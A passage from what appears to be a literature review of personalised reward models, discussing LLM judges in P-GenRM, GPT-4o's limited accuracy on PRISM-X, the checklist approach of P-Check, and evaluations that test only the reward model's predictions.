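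*P-GenRM* uses GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges so that the reward model doesn't grade the policy trained against it. But in PRISM-X, GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite conversation only 40% of the time, so high ratings from such judges may not mean that users would be satisfied. *P-Check* (Seo, 2026) reports gains in both reward accuracy and personalised generation from a reward model that writes a checklist for judging answers.

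Many evaluations still test only the reward model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which updates a reward model for each user at test time, measures success by how often the model predicts choices correctly on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. Comparing it with a pooled baseline on the same data can show whether user context improves those predictions, but not whether a policy trained on the rewards would write better answers for each user.
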